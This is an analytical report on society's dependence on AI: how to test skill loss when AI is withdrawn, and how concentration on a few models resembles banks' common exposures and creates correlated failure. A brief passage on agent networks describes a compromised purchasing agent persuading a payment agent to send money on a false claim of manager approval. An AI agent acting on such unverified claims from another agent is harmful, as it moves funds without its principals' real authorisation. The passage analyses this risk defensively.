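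A rising error count is hard to interpret, as the worked example shows. Suppose the occupation handles a million cases a year. In the first year it delegates 100,000 and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which makes 5,000 errors. In the fifth year it delegates 300,000 and gets 3 per cent wrong, which makes 9,000. The count has risen by 80 per cent even though the work has become more accurate. Dividing by the number of delegated cases doesn't solve the problem, because the error rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent while the withdrawal loss grows from 5 points to 17. An official watching the count would worry about accuracy instead of the growing withdrawal loss, and one watching the rate would see no reason to worry.

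An incident reveals something about dependence only if the AI fails and somebody notices. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a mistake on one occasion, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning. Lawyers who file a brief with cases invented by AI have overrelied on it, even if they could have written a good brief themselves. An accountant who can no longer close the books without AI causes no incident as long as the software is right. The Basel Committee rejected low loan losses as a warning signal for a similar reason, because banks' losses are low in both safe and dangerous expansions.

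Even a complete record of AI failures would show only how often people needed their own skills, not whether they still had them.

### What a repeated test without AI would need

The nearest existing model is PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds whose mathematics scores Park and colleagues used. It tests a representative sample of pupils every few years and keeps the results comparable. But it wasn't built to measure dependence on AI, and it doesn't test pupils on the same problems with and without AI. No similar test exists for radiologists, programmers or benefit officers.

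**Tasks.** The test should cover work that people already delegate to AI and that would do serious harm if it went wrong. It needs cases with known answers, including rare cases. Testers should secretly repeat some cases in every round so that they don't mistake a harder test for a loss of skill. Each person would do some cases with AI, others of equal difficulty without it, and a third set with mistakes planted in the AI's answers. The third set covers another part of dependence, since someone who works well alone may still accept a wrong answer from a system that is usually right. Testers should record scores rather than passes, for the reason the pilots' results illustrate.

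Testers should choose participants at random from a professional register or a payroll and make it hard to refuse, because volunteers would probably be more confident than their colleagues. Each round should include some people from earlier rounds, to show whether experts are losing skill, and some recent entrants, to show whether novices are acquiring it. If scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, testers need about 250 people per round for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point fall, and about 1,000 for a one-point fall.

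The testers also have to count the people who can still do the work. Suppose a region has 60,000 urgent scans a year and enough radiologists to read 20,000 of them without AI. Those radiologists may score as well as ever on tests, but 40,000 scans would go unread if the AI failed. A hospital that has dismissed its night staff has nobody to test, so a survey of individuals would miss it when its dependence on AI was greatest.

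How often to test depends on how fast the skill fades. Park and colleagues say their forgetting rates differ by a factor of about 25, from 0.002 to 0.047, but the lower rate is per month and the higher one is per classroom session. Their rate for colonoscopy is 0.02 a week, or about 0.087 a month, which is more than forty times their monthly rate of 0.002 for flying. The exact numbers are uncertain, but it makes sense to test a fast-fading skill every year and a slow-fading one every few years. Very frequent tests would also give the people tested practice, which is good for them but would make them more skilled than the colleagues they are supposed to represent.

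Testing 250 people for half a day each would cost €100,000 in staff time, assuming €100 an hour. Testing twenty occupations this way once a year would cost €2 million, plus the expense of writing the cases and checking the answers. Some employers could get a rougher result for less money by copying the Polish centres and running the AI only on certain days, chosen at random. That tests people on real work, but some patients or customers would get worse service if the AI is better. Simulators and old cases are safer where a mistake could kill someone.

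The first round of measurement is the most urgent. The Polish study was possible only because the centres had records from before the AI arrived. Once nearly everyone in an occupation works with AI, a tester can still measure the withdrawal loss, but without an earlier score they can't tell how much of it is skill that people once had and have since lost.

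## Does reliance on a few models resemble banks' common exposures?

A test of how well people work without AI can't show how many of them would lose it on the same day. That depends on what their AI systems have in common. Banks can fail together because they hold the same loans or because they have lent to one another. Users of AI could fail together in three ways:

- Their supplier has an outage or withdraws the service.
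- They all use the same model, and it is wrong for all of them.
- They use different models that make the same mistakes, because developers trained them in similar ways.

### Which financial risk does each one resemble?

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the ESRB's scientific committee, trace systemic risk in finance to five sources: common exposures, interconnectedness, leverage, liquidity mismatches (depositors can withdraw money faster than a bank can recover it) and lack of substitutability (nobody else can quickly provide the service). They rank the features of AI that could make these worse. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by the concentration of suppliers, which creates single points of failure, and the uniformity of models, which leads to correlated exposures.

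| What happens | Closest counterpart in finance | Does a second supplier help? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier stops serving its users | Interlinkage, made worse by a lack of substitutes | Yes, unless both suppliers rely on the same data centres |
| A shared model is wrong for everyone | Common exposure | Yes, if the second model errs on different cases |
| Different models make the same mistakes | Common exposure hidden behind different brands | Only a little |

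Sharing a supplier creates an unusual kind of interlinkage. An outage hits all the supplier's customers directly, with no chain of failures in between, and a customer's failure does the supplier little harm. The customers are more like banks that all use one payment system than banks that lend to each other.

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, makes a similar distinction. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report separates concentration risk, which is dependence on common suppliers, from correlation risk, in which different systems respond or fail in similar ways. Concentration can be hidden, because products from different companies may share a model or a cloud service. Correlation can do harm even when every system is running normally. A mistake in a shared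 model falls between the two categories, because the users depend on one supplier but nothing has stopped working.

The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, and doesn't estimate how often such failures happen or what they cost. An insurer has good reason to worry about them, since its business relies on customers not all making claims at once. The University of St. Gallen's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that failures could spread across whole industries, but interviews can't establish how likely that is.

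### When the supplier stops

Short interruptions are common. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models returned errors for 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a page on IsAIDownNow, which tracks AI services. The errors affected the chatbot, the coding agent and the connection other companies use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic's notice named five models and mentioned others, so switching to another Claude model would have been a poor fallback. Two days later, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding service had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). In each case, only some users reported trouble, and a firm with accounts at both companies could have switched to the other one.

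A backup account with another chatbot would have been less useful on 3 September 2026. Kapoor (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally*, reported that users of all three had problems at the same time, as did some users of Google's Gemini. The report relied on complaints collected by the site Downdetector. These can show that several services failed together, but not why. The services may have shared a cloud provider, or people who couldn't reach one chatbot may have overloaded another.

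The difference between those explanations matters for anyone planning a fallback. Suppose two services are each down for 1 per cent of the year. If their outages are independent, they are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each service's outages come from a data centre that they share, they are down together for about 44 hours. Each service's total downtime is the same in both cases, so a customer can't use it to tell which case applies.

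A withdrawal of access can last much longer than an outage. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data-protection authority. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) notes that researchers have since used the ban as a natural experiment on reliance in finance. A withdrawal ends only when a company or an authority changes its mind, so users can't simply wait for engineers to fix it, as they can in an outage. The closest equivalent in finance is a lender's refusal to renew a loan. The Italian ban covered one product in one country, so people could turn to other tools. It would have been far more serious for a firm that had built its work around ChatGPT and given up the alternatives.

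### Why a shared shock doesn't average out

For the case of a shared model, Nagaraj and Lee give a simple formula. They consider many AI agents, meaning systems that take actions as well as produce answers, which all run on one model. Treat each agent as one user. A user's loss in any period has two parts:

loss = shared shock + individual error

The shared shock costs every user the amount M and happens with probability p. Individual errors differ from user to user, are independent of each other and average μ (mu). Now take the average across all users:

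average loss = shared shock + average of the individual errors

As the number of users grows, the last term approaches μ, because users' good and bad luck cancel out. The shared shock doesn't shrink, because every user suffers the same one.

Suppose the shock costs 100 and has a probability of 1 per cent, and individual errors cost 2 on average. The expected loss is 1% × 100 + 2, or 3. The expected shortfall in the worst 5 per cent of periods comes out much higher. A fifth of those periods contain the shock and have an average loss of 102. With very many users, the other four-fifths have an average loss of about 2. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.2 × 102 + 0.8 × 2, or 22. In general, if the shock is rarer than the share of worst cases, t, that a regulator looks at:

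expected shortfall = M × p ÷ t + μ

The number of users doesn't appear in this formula. To see how quickly the result approaches the formula's value, suppose each user's individual error has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 20 and otherwise causes none, so the average loss is again 2.

| Number of users | Expected shortfall without a shared shock | Expected shortfall with a shared shock |
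|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 36.4 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 23.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 22.1 |
| Limit | 2 | 22 |

Without the shared shock, adding users removes almost all the risk. With it, most of the reduction comes from the first hundred users, and adding more reduces the risk by almost nothing. Nagaraj and Lee note that the mathematics is the same as in the standard model of a large loan portfolio, where one borrower's bad luck averages out but a recession doesn't. The parallel with common exposure is therefore exact within the model. But they assume that a shared shock exists, and their numbers are illustrative, so a regulator can't use the formula to work out how large or likely a real one is.

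Spreading users across several models can leave the expected shortfall in the worst 5 per cent of periods unchanged while greatly reducing it in the worst 1 per cent. Suppose five models each serve a fifth of the users, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a shock. A shock to one model raises the average loss by 20, instead of 100 when everyone uses the same model, but at least one model suffers a shock in about 5 per cent of periods instead of 1 per cent. The expected shortfall in the worst 5 per cent of periods is still 22, but in the worst 1 per cent it falls from 102 to about 24. A regulator who looked only at the worst 5 per cent would miss this benefit.

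### Do users of one model fail at the same time?

An outage affects everyone using the service at the time, while a flaw in a model affects only the users who give it the kind of case it gets wrong. Suppose fifty hospitals use one system that misses a rare type of fracture. Patients with that fracture arrive at different hospitals on different days, so the errors occur at a fairly steady rate. These errors do harm, and a supervisor should want to find them, but they don't make all fifty hospitals fail on the same day.

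A shared flaw becomes a shared shock when many users meet the same hard case at once. This could happen because of a faulty update, a new virus that looks unusual on scans, or a scanner that many hospitals buy in the same year. This condition matters less for banks with the same mortgages, because a fall in house prices reduces the value of all their loans together. Reliance on a few models therefore most resembles common exposure in fields where users face the same question at the same moment, such as financial markets.

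Forecasting is one such field, and there the effect of a shared model can be very strong. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* had ten AI agents bet on 50 questions. The correlation between the errors of two agents on the same model, across four families of models, averaged 0.68. A standard formula converts that into the number of independent forecasters who would be equally useful:

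effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten agents this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, as *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports. The market of ten agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, but the other nine agents added very little.

### Different models, same mistakes

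Changing to a different model helps only if it gets different cases wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models err differently, using multiple-choice questions and over 350 language models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 42 per cent on another. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time on the first set and about 13 per cent on the second.

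When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More worryingly, accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them with different designs. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike. Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting enough to mislead independent people too. The cause makes little difference to a user who needs a second opinion, since both models still give the same wrong answer.

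In forecasting, such a correlation can easily mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as causes. But good forecasters who never speak to each other will also miss in the same direction when something surprising happens. If three people each give a coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, their errors match perfectly on every toss. Much of the reported correlation may therefore come from the events rather than the models.

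#### How often do all the models fail?

Someone who can consult many models cares less about pairs than about cases that defeat every model. Chen showed that the correlations between pairs can't determine how common those cases are. Take three models and four questions, with the models' failures arranged in two ways:

| | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A fails | A and B fail |
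| Question 2 | B fails | A and C fail |
| Question 3 | C fails | B and C fail |
| Question 4 | All three fail | None fails |

In both arrangements, each model fails two questions and each pair of models fails exactly one question together, so a tester who looked only at pairs would see no difference. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in one arrangement and on none in the other.

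Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure across 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with the 2.3 per cent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The prediction used a Gaussian copula, a formula that banks also used to price bundles of loans. Chen notes that banks had a similar problem, because the correlation that fitted ordinary losses was too low for extreme ones. With only 17 cases, the true rate of joint failure could be from 3 to 8 per cent. Some of the 17 may also be errors in the answer key, which would look like failures of every model. But Chen also found joint failures in programming, at a rate of 7.9 per cent.

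Multiple-choice tests can make a group of models look more diverse than it is, because at least one of 67 models is likely to guess the correct answer. Most real work has no list of possible answers, and when Chen put graduate-level science questions to the models without one, all of them failed on the same 12.7 per cent.

#### What does a second family of models add?

The most recent evidence suggests that switching to a different family of models is a weak remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge simple claims and counted the false claims that both accepted. If two models each accept a share e of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is:

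both wrong = e² + r × e × (1 − e)

Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept 9.8 per cent of false claims (4% + 0.36 × 16%). Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2 per cent. Halving each model's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 4.2 per cent. A more accurate second model would therefore help much more than one whose errors were only less correlated with the first model's.

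The experiments with 15 downloadable models gave similar results. Choosing the second model from another family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a slightly different method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. These judgements came from simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, so the exact figures may not hold for written answers or for the leading commercial models.

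Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, so it gives a minimum for the number of shared errors and can't show that two models are independent.

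A hospital that buys AI systems from two suppliers is well protected against an outage at one of them, but poorly protected against a mistake that both systems make. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sensibly concludes that auditors should compare how models behave, because who made them is a weak guide to whether they fail independently.

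### When agents affect each other

AI agents increasingly read each other's output and ask each other to do things, which creates a channel much closer to the falling dominoes of banking. Nagaraj and Lee model how a fault or an attack spreads through such a network. The key number is:

branching ratio = links per agent × chance that a link transmits the fault

This ratio is the average number of other agents that each affected agent affects. If each agent has four links and each link transmits the fault with 20 per cent probability, the ratio is 0.8. Each round of failures is then smaller than the last, and the fault dies out. If the probability is 30 per cent, the ratio is 1.2, and in a large network the fault can reach about 31 per cent of the agents. At a ratio of 2, it can reach about 80 per cent. When the ratio is near 1, a small increase can therefore turn a local fault into a widespread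 one.

An operator can reduce the ratio by using different models, so that an attack on one fails on another, or by dividing the network into isolated groups. But an agent can also pass on a fault by persuasion, without any technical flaw. A compromised purchasing agent might tell a payment agent that a manager has approved a transfer, and the payment agent might then send the money using its own legitimate permissions. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, technical links have a ratio of 0.8 and persuasive messages a ratio of 0.4. Each looks safe alone, but together they add up to 1.2. Using different models may offer little protection against persuasion, because a convincing false story could work on all of them.

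They also show that agents on entirely different models can move together if they copy each other more under stress. Suppose each agent's loss is its own error, averaging 2, plus a fraction λ of the average loss of the others. For a large group, the average loss is then:

average loss = 2 ÷ (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.5 in calm periods and 0.9 in stressed ones, the average loss is 4 in a calm period and 20 in a stressed one. The agents share no model and no direct shock, but their losses still rise together. With stress in 1 per cent of periods, the expected loss is about 4.2 and the expected shortfall in the worst 5 per cent is 7.2. If λ were always 0.5, losses would be higher than without copying, but they would still average out.

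The result depends on agents copying each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that no experiment has tested whether they do. They cite mixed evidence on copying in general. In a 2025 replication of a classic experiment on herding, language models followed their own private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals. Models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, but still missed most of those opportunities. The tendency to copy therefore seems to depend partly on what operators tell the agents to do.

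#### Evidence from simulated markets

Simulations that the European Central Bank published in May 2026 also suggest that investors who share a model don't always rush to withdraw together. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund. Some were simple algorithms that learn by trial and error. After losing money in a few defaults during training, they all learned to withdraw, even when the fund was sound. The other investors were language models, which never withdrew when the economy was strong. In middling conditions, some withdrew and others didn't, although they were identical and had the same instructions.

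The simulated investors split because economic theory allows two reasonable outcomes in those conditions. It is sensible for an investor to stay if everyone else stays and to leave if everyone else leaves. The simulation therefore shows that copies of one model can disagree when a question has no single right answer. It doesn't test what happens when the model has a blind spot. The investors also agreed again when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, which is closer to what real investors face.

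Meng and Chen argue that similar AI signals already affect markets. In their model, AI-driven investors share part of the error in their signals, their trades move prices, and those prices then influence the value the AI is trying to predict. They estimate a signal correlation of about 0.60 from the holdings of 10,957 American institutions between 2013 and 2024, and conclude that extreme losses are 18 to 54 per cent larger as a result. In the model, correlated signals alone make prices more volatile, but this amplification of extreme losses also requires the feedback from prices.

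Those percentages are uncertain. Meng and Chen's estimate that 70 per cent of institutions have adopted AI is based partly on how similar the institutions' holdings have become, but portfolios can also converge because investors follow the same indices or trends. Most of the data also predate the widespread use of language models. The study describes a plausible mechanism for finance, where everyone reacts to the same prices, but gives weak evidence of how large the effect is.

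### What users gain by sharing

A case for spreading users across more models has to account for the benefits of concentration. The most obvious is accuracy, because many people choose the same model when it is the best available. Chen found that combining models rarely beat using the best single model unless the user had a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

A simulated job market by Kim and colleagues shows the trade-off. Employers hired the best-qualified applicants when each used the latest model from one of several companies, even though those models tend to make similar mistakes. They did worst when all used the same randomly chosen model. But applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they wanted when all employers used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose between them.

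In one test, 20 employers each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to select them, about 20 per cent of applicants received no interviews, compared with only about 0.3 per cent if employers had chosen at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs, but similar models can also lead every employer to reject a good candidate.

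Quick repair is another advantage of sharing a supplier. During the Claude outage of 23 November, Anthropic identified the cause within 8 minutes of its first notice and deployed a fix within 18, although service took another hour to return to normal. Few hospitals or small firms could match that with their own systems. A large supplier can also employ security specialists whom most of its customers couldn't afford, and can correct a flaw for everyone at once. But a faulty update would reach everyone just as quickly, and an attacker who found a flaw before the supplier could use it against every customer.

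The earlier example allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose each user could run a separate model, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a shock that causes a loss of 100. Suppose also that these models are slightly worse, so individual errors cause an average loss of 3 instead of 2.

| | One shared model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per user | 3 | 4 |
| Expected shortfall of the average loss, with very many users | 22 | 4 |

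Each user does better with the shared model, because the chance of a shock is the same and ordinary errors do less harm, but the group does far worse in its worst periods. The users are like the hundred banks with the same mortgages, except that the banks didn't get that benefit in return for the shared risk.

Whether the group should accept that risk depends on how much worse it is to fail together than to fail alone. Using separate models leaves each user worse off by 1 per period. A shock has a probability of 1 per cent, and a user hit alone loses 100, so separate models are worthwhile only if each user would lose at least 200 in a shock that hits everyone. For an office that uses AI to polish its emails, failing together is hardly worse than failing alone, so the better shared model is the sensible choice. For the fifty hospitals that planned to send each other their urgent scans, failing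 together could easily be more than twice as bad, because a hospital that fails alone has forty-nine others to turn to.

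## What should be measured if dependence is concentrated?

To measure the risk that the fifty hospitals fail together, a regulator would need to know how concentrated supply is, how often different models fail on the same cases, how long users would take to switch, and how much each provider adds to the total loss. Concentration is the easiest of these to measure and misread.

### Concentration at each layer

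The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares. If four vendors each have a quarter of the market, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If customers are of similar size, the index is also the chance that two random customers have the same vendor.

If three of the four vendors resell the same model under their own brands, one supplier has 75 per cent of the model layer and the other has 25 per cent. The index at that layer is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. Two random customers therefore have a five in eight chance of sharing a model, compared with a one in four chance of sharing a vendor.

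The industry has further layers below the model. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial regulators across countries. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply of generative AI into chips, computing infrastructure (mainly cloud services), training data, models and applications. The example might continue like this:

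| Layer | Suppliers | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Four vendors with equal shares | 0.25 |
| Model | One model behind three vendors, another behind the fourth | 0.625 |
| Cloud | One company hosts both models | 1 |
| Chips | One manufacturer | 1 |

A hospital choosing a vendor sees only the top row. The FSB considers chips the most concentrated layer in practice, and work at the Bank for International Settlements that Gambacorta presented found concentration at every layer. But layers with the same index can differ in danger. If the cloud company's data centres fail, the service stops within minutes, whereas if the chip manufacturer stops deliveries, the chips already installed keep working and users feel the shortage over months. A regulator should therefore report the index for each layer instead of an average.

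The right index also depends on the kind of failure. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its learned parameters, so that anyone can run a copy. Suppose five companies each host the same open-weight model for a fifth of the users. The index is 0.2 for outages, because each host can fail on its own, but 1 for errors, because every copy has the same flaws.

Market shares should reflect dependence as well as use. Suppose the two hospitals from the start of the report have different suppliers. If a regulator counts all scans, the first hospital's supplier has 60,000 of 60,900, or 98.5 per cent, and the index is 0.97. But that hospital's radiologists read every scan anyway. If the regulator counts only the scans that nobody could read without the AI, all 900 belong to the other supplier and the index is 1. The index is almost the same under both counts, but the company to worry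 about is different.

### What the market-share figures can show

Some of the best public figures come from surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The FSB reports that the top three AI model providers made up 44 per cent of those that firms named in 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use.

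These totals limit the possible values of the Herfindahl index even when each company's share is unknown. For models, the index was at most about 0.06 in 2022, a value it would reach only if every large supplier had about 6 per cent. In 2024 it was at least 0.065, the value if the top three had equal shares and all the others were tiny. Concentration therefore rose, however the leaders divided the market. But the 2024 index was at most about 0.19, below the 0.25 that four equal vendors would produce. For cloud services it was at least 0.19.

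The model figures count how often firms named a provider, not how much they used it or spent on it. A bank that lets a few employees try a chatbot counts as much as one that checks every payment with the same supplier's model. If each firm names three providers, a company that does 95 per cent of everyone's work can't get more than a third of the mentions. The FSB found that firms classify models differently. After adapting a bought model, some firms still call it "third-party", while others call it "internally developed", which hides the original supplier. The figures are also two years old and cover only one industry in one country.

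Shares by usage or spending would avoid some of these problems, but they can rank providers differently. If one provider handles 80 per cent of all text at €1 per unit and another handles the rest at €10 per unit, the first has the larger share of usage, but the second receives 71 per cent of the spending. Spending also leaves out firms that run open-weight models on their own computers and pay the developer nothing. Usage is probably the better guide to how many tasks a failure would interrupt, but neither measure shows which of those tasks people could do themselves.

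### Joint failure

To measure shared errors, a tester gives different models the same cases and counts how often they fail together. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 10 cases, so a second opinion would catch about 90 of the first model's errors. If both are wrong in 60 cases, a second opinion would catch only 40.

This number changes what the Herfindahl index means. Pick two users at random and give them the same case. They have the same model with a probability equal to the index, H. If users of one model always get the same answer, then:

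chance that both are wrong = H × 10% + (1 − H) × joint failure rate

| | Independent models (1% joint failure) | Overlapping errors (6% joint failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Four vendors, two models (H = 0.625) | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Four vendors, four models (H = 0.25) | 3.3% | 7.0% |

If the models err independently, using four models instead of two cuts in half the chance that both users are wrong. If their errors overlap, the same change lowers that chance by less than a fifth. Studies have found that different companies' models share errors, so a competition authority could reduce concentration a lot but make users only slightly safer from shared mistakes.

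Joint failure gets harder to measure as models improve, because testers can learn about it only from errors. A model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time makes about 50 mistakes in 500 cases. If a second model repeats 60 per cent of those mistakes, that percentage is accurate to within about 14 points as an estimate of the overlap. With a 1 per cent error rate, the tester needs 5,000 cases for the same precision. The cases should come from work that people actually delegate, with extra ones from situations that many users would meet at once, such as images from a new scanner. Testers should also record the cases that every model gets wrong, since they can't work out how common those are from results for pairs.

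### The time and cost of switching

Concentration does less harm if users can leave quickly. Shelby sorts AI systems into three classes. A system is substitutable if the firm using it could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, and irreducible if neither is possible. Shelby leaves a numerical score to future work.

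A simple measure could build on British financial rules, which require firms to decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable and to show that they can stay within that limit. A regulator could divide the time a firm needs to switch models by the longest interruption it can tolerate. If a bank can manage for 24 hours without its payment checks but needs 72 hours to connect and test another model, the ratio is 3. Keeping a second model connected and testing it regularly might cut the switch to 12 hours and the ratio to 0.5. The bank would then be paying for a model it hardly uses, so its regulator should record that cost next to the ratio.

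The FSB suggests comparing the price and performance of widely used AI services, which are available in public rankings. This comparison shows whether a good alternative exists, but not how long a firm would need to adopt it. That depends on how deeply the firm has built its current model into its other software. The FSB expects AI agents to increase this reliance, since developers design them to work with many business tools. Open-weight models can reduce it, because a firm can keep a copy on its own machines.

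Banks should also show that they can switch cloud providers. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, called for tested contingency options for cloud services that support critical functions. But a test by a single bank can mislead, because other customers are not trying to switch at the same time. Suppose one provider has 75 per cent of the market and its rival has 25 per cent, with enough spare computing power to take on a fifth more work. If the larger provider fails, the rival can absorb another 5 per cent of the market. Only one in fifteen of the stranded users can switch, even if all of them have successfully tested their backups. A regulator therefore needs to know the rival's spare capacity as well as each firm's switching time.

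### Each provider's share of the loss

Suppose a country relies on two AI providers, A and B. If only one fails, its users move to the other and the cost is €10 million. If both fail, nobody has a fallback and the cost is €50 million.

A regulator who removes one provider at a time finds two losses of €10 million and accounts for only €20 million of the €50 million. Charging each provider for what it adds when the other has already failed makes the opposite mistake, since each then adds €40 million and the total is €80 million. The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages what a provider adds over every order in which the failures could happen:

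| Order of failure | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | €10m | €40m |
| B, then A | €40m | €10m |
| Average (Shapley value) | €25m | €25m |

The two shares add up to €50 million, as a charge for systemic risk requires. The calculation assumes that both providers fail, so a regulator also has to estimate how likely that is. Suppose each fails in 1 per cent of years. If their failures are independent, the expected loss is about €203,000 a year, almost all of it from single failures. If half of each provider's failures coincide with the other's, perhaps because they share a data centre, the expected loss rises to €350,000 a year. The Shapley method assigns half of that, €175,000, to each provider.

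### Drills and guesses in place of prices

Share prices, which finance uses to estimate such losses, would be little help here, even for a publicly traded AI company. They reflect what its shareholders would lose, but most of the losses from an outage fall on its users. A regulator has to rely on outage drills and expert estimates instead.

In a drill, a hospital or bank switches off its AI for an afternoon and counts the delays and mistakes. This can give a reasonable estimate of the harm from a short failure at one provider. It probably understates the harm from a long one, because staff know the drill is coming and can leave much of the work until the evening. Real outages come without warning, so they make better experiments. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price volatility and the gap between buying and selling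 prices. These effects show that investors use the service, but they don't measure the harm.

No government would switch off both providers across a whole country to find out what that costs, so experts would have to guess the €50 million in the example. Each provider's Shapley value is half of that guess. If one expert says €30 million and another says €80 million, each provider's share is either €15 million or €40 million. More providers make this worse, because ten can fail in 1,023 combinations and a drill can test few of those. Estimates this weak could help a regulator decide which provider to inspect first, but they couldn't justify a charge in euros.

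Firms' own ratings of their AI uses don't fully measure systemic risk. In the British survey, firms rated only about 16 per cent of their third-party AI uses, and 12 per cent of their uses of foundation models, as highly material. Each rating may be correct for the firm that gave it, but that firm has no reason to include the extra harm that occurs when its competitors, and the firms that might have helped it, lose the same model at the same time.

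### Many small vendors on one model

Borio warns that small institutions can be systemically important as a group, which would apply to the hundred banks with the same mortgages. If each bank is small, a regulator who sets strict rules only for the biggest banks would miss them all.

For AI, the small institutions could be a hundred software vendors, each with 1 per cent of the market, that all build on one base model. The Herfindahl index at the application layer is 0.01, which looks like healthy competition. If one vendor goes bankrupt, its customers switch to another at a total cost of, say, €100,000. Removing the vendors one at a time therefore gives a combined loss of €10 million. If the base model fails, all hundred products stop together and the loss might be €50 million. Each vendor's Shapley value would then be €500,000. These values add up to the full loss, but they spread the blame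 over a hundred firms that could do little about the cause. The regulator should calculate contributions at the model layer, where the whole €50 million is attributed to one company.

The Swiss financial regulator's surveys suggest that small firms are already in this position. The FSB reports that the surveys found many smaller institutions rely entirely on outside suppliers for their AI applications. Over 90 per cent of the firms using AI in 2024 used chatbots from AI companies.

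The FSB proposes counting the systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI. This would leave out a thousand small lenders that use the same base model. The FSB also proposes counting the institutions that use each popular pre-trained model, which would include those lenders. That count is harder to collect because a firm often has no formal contract with the model's developer, so a list of contracts would show a hundred vendors but might not include the model.

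### What official bodies collect and ask for

The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption. Fewer than half did so every year, and none more often. Their work covers some of the four measures better than others.

| Measure | Example of an indicator the FSB suggests | What authorities were doing |
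|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Critical AI services that depend on one provider or closely connected providers | Several looked at which providers firms use most; a few studied the supply chain |
| Joint failure | Institutions using each popular pre-trained model | Few collected any data on correlated behaviour |
| Switching | Price and performance of widely used AI services | Little sign of in-depth work |
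| Contribution to total loss | Systemically important institutions that rely on outside AI for critical operations | A few asked firms to rate how critical their AI uses are |

The FSB acknowledges that its indicators of correlated behaviour are only proxies, because no direct measures exist yet. Counting a model's users shows how many could be wrong together, but finding out how often that would happen requires testing the model.

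The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that dependence on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure could create systemic risk. An AI Consortium that the Bank set up the same year made this one of its main subjects. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that, according to the group's minutes, concentration stems from underlying characteristics of AI. If so, regulators can't expect it to disappear as the market matures, and they will have to keep measuring it.

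Britain also has a law that covers the providers themselves. As Shelby explains, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators then oversee the company directly. But a company whose model was used by every hospital but no bank would fall outside that definition.

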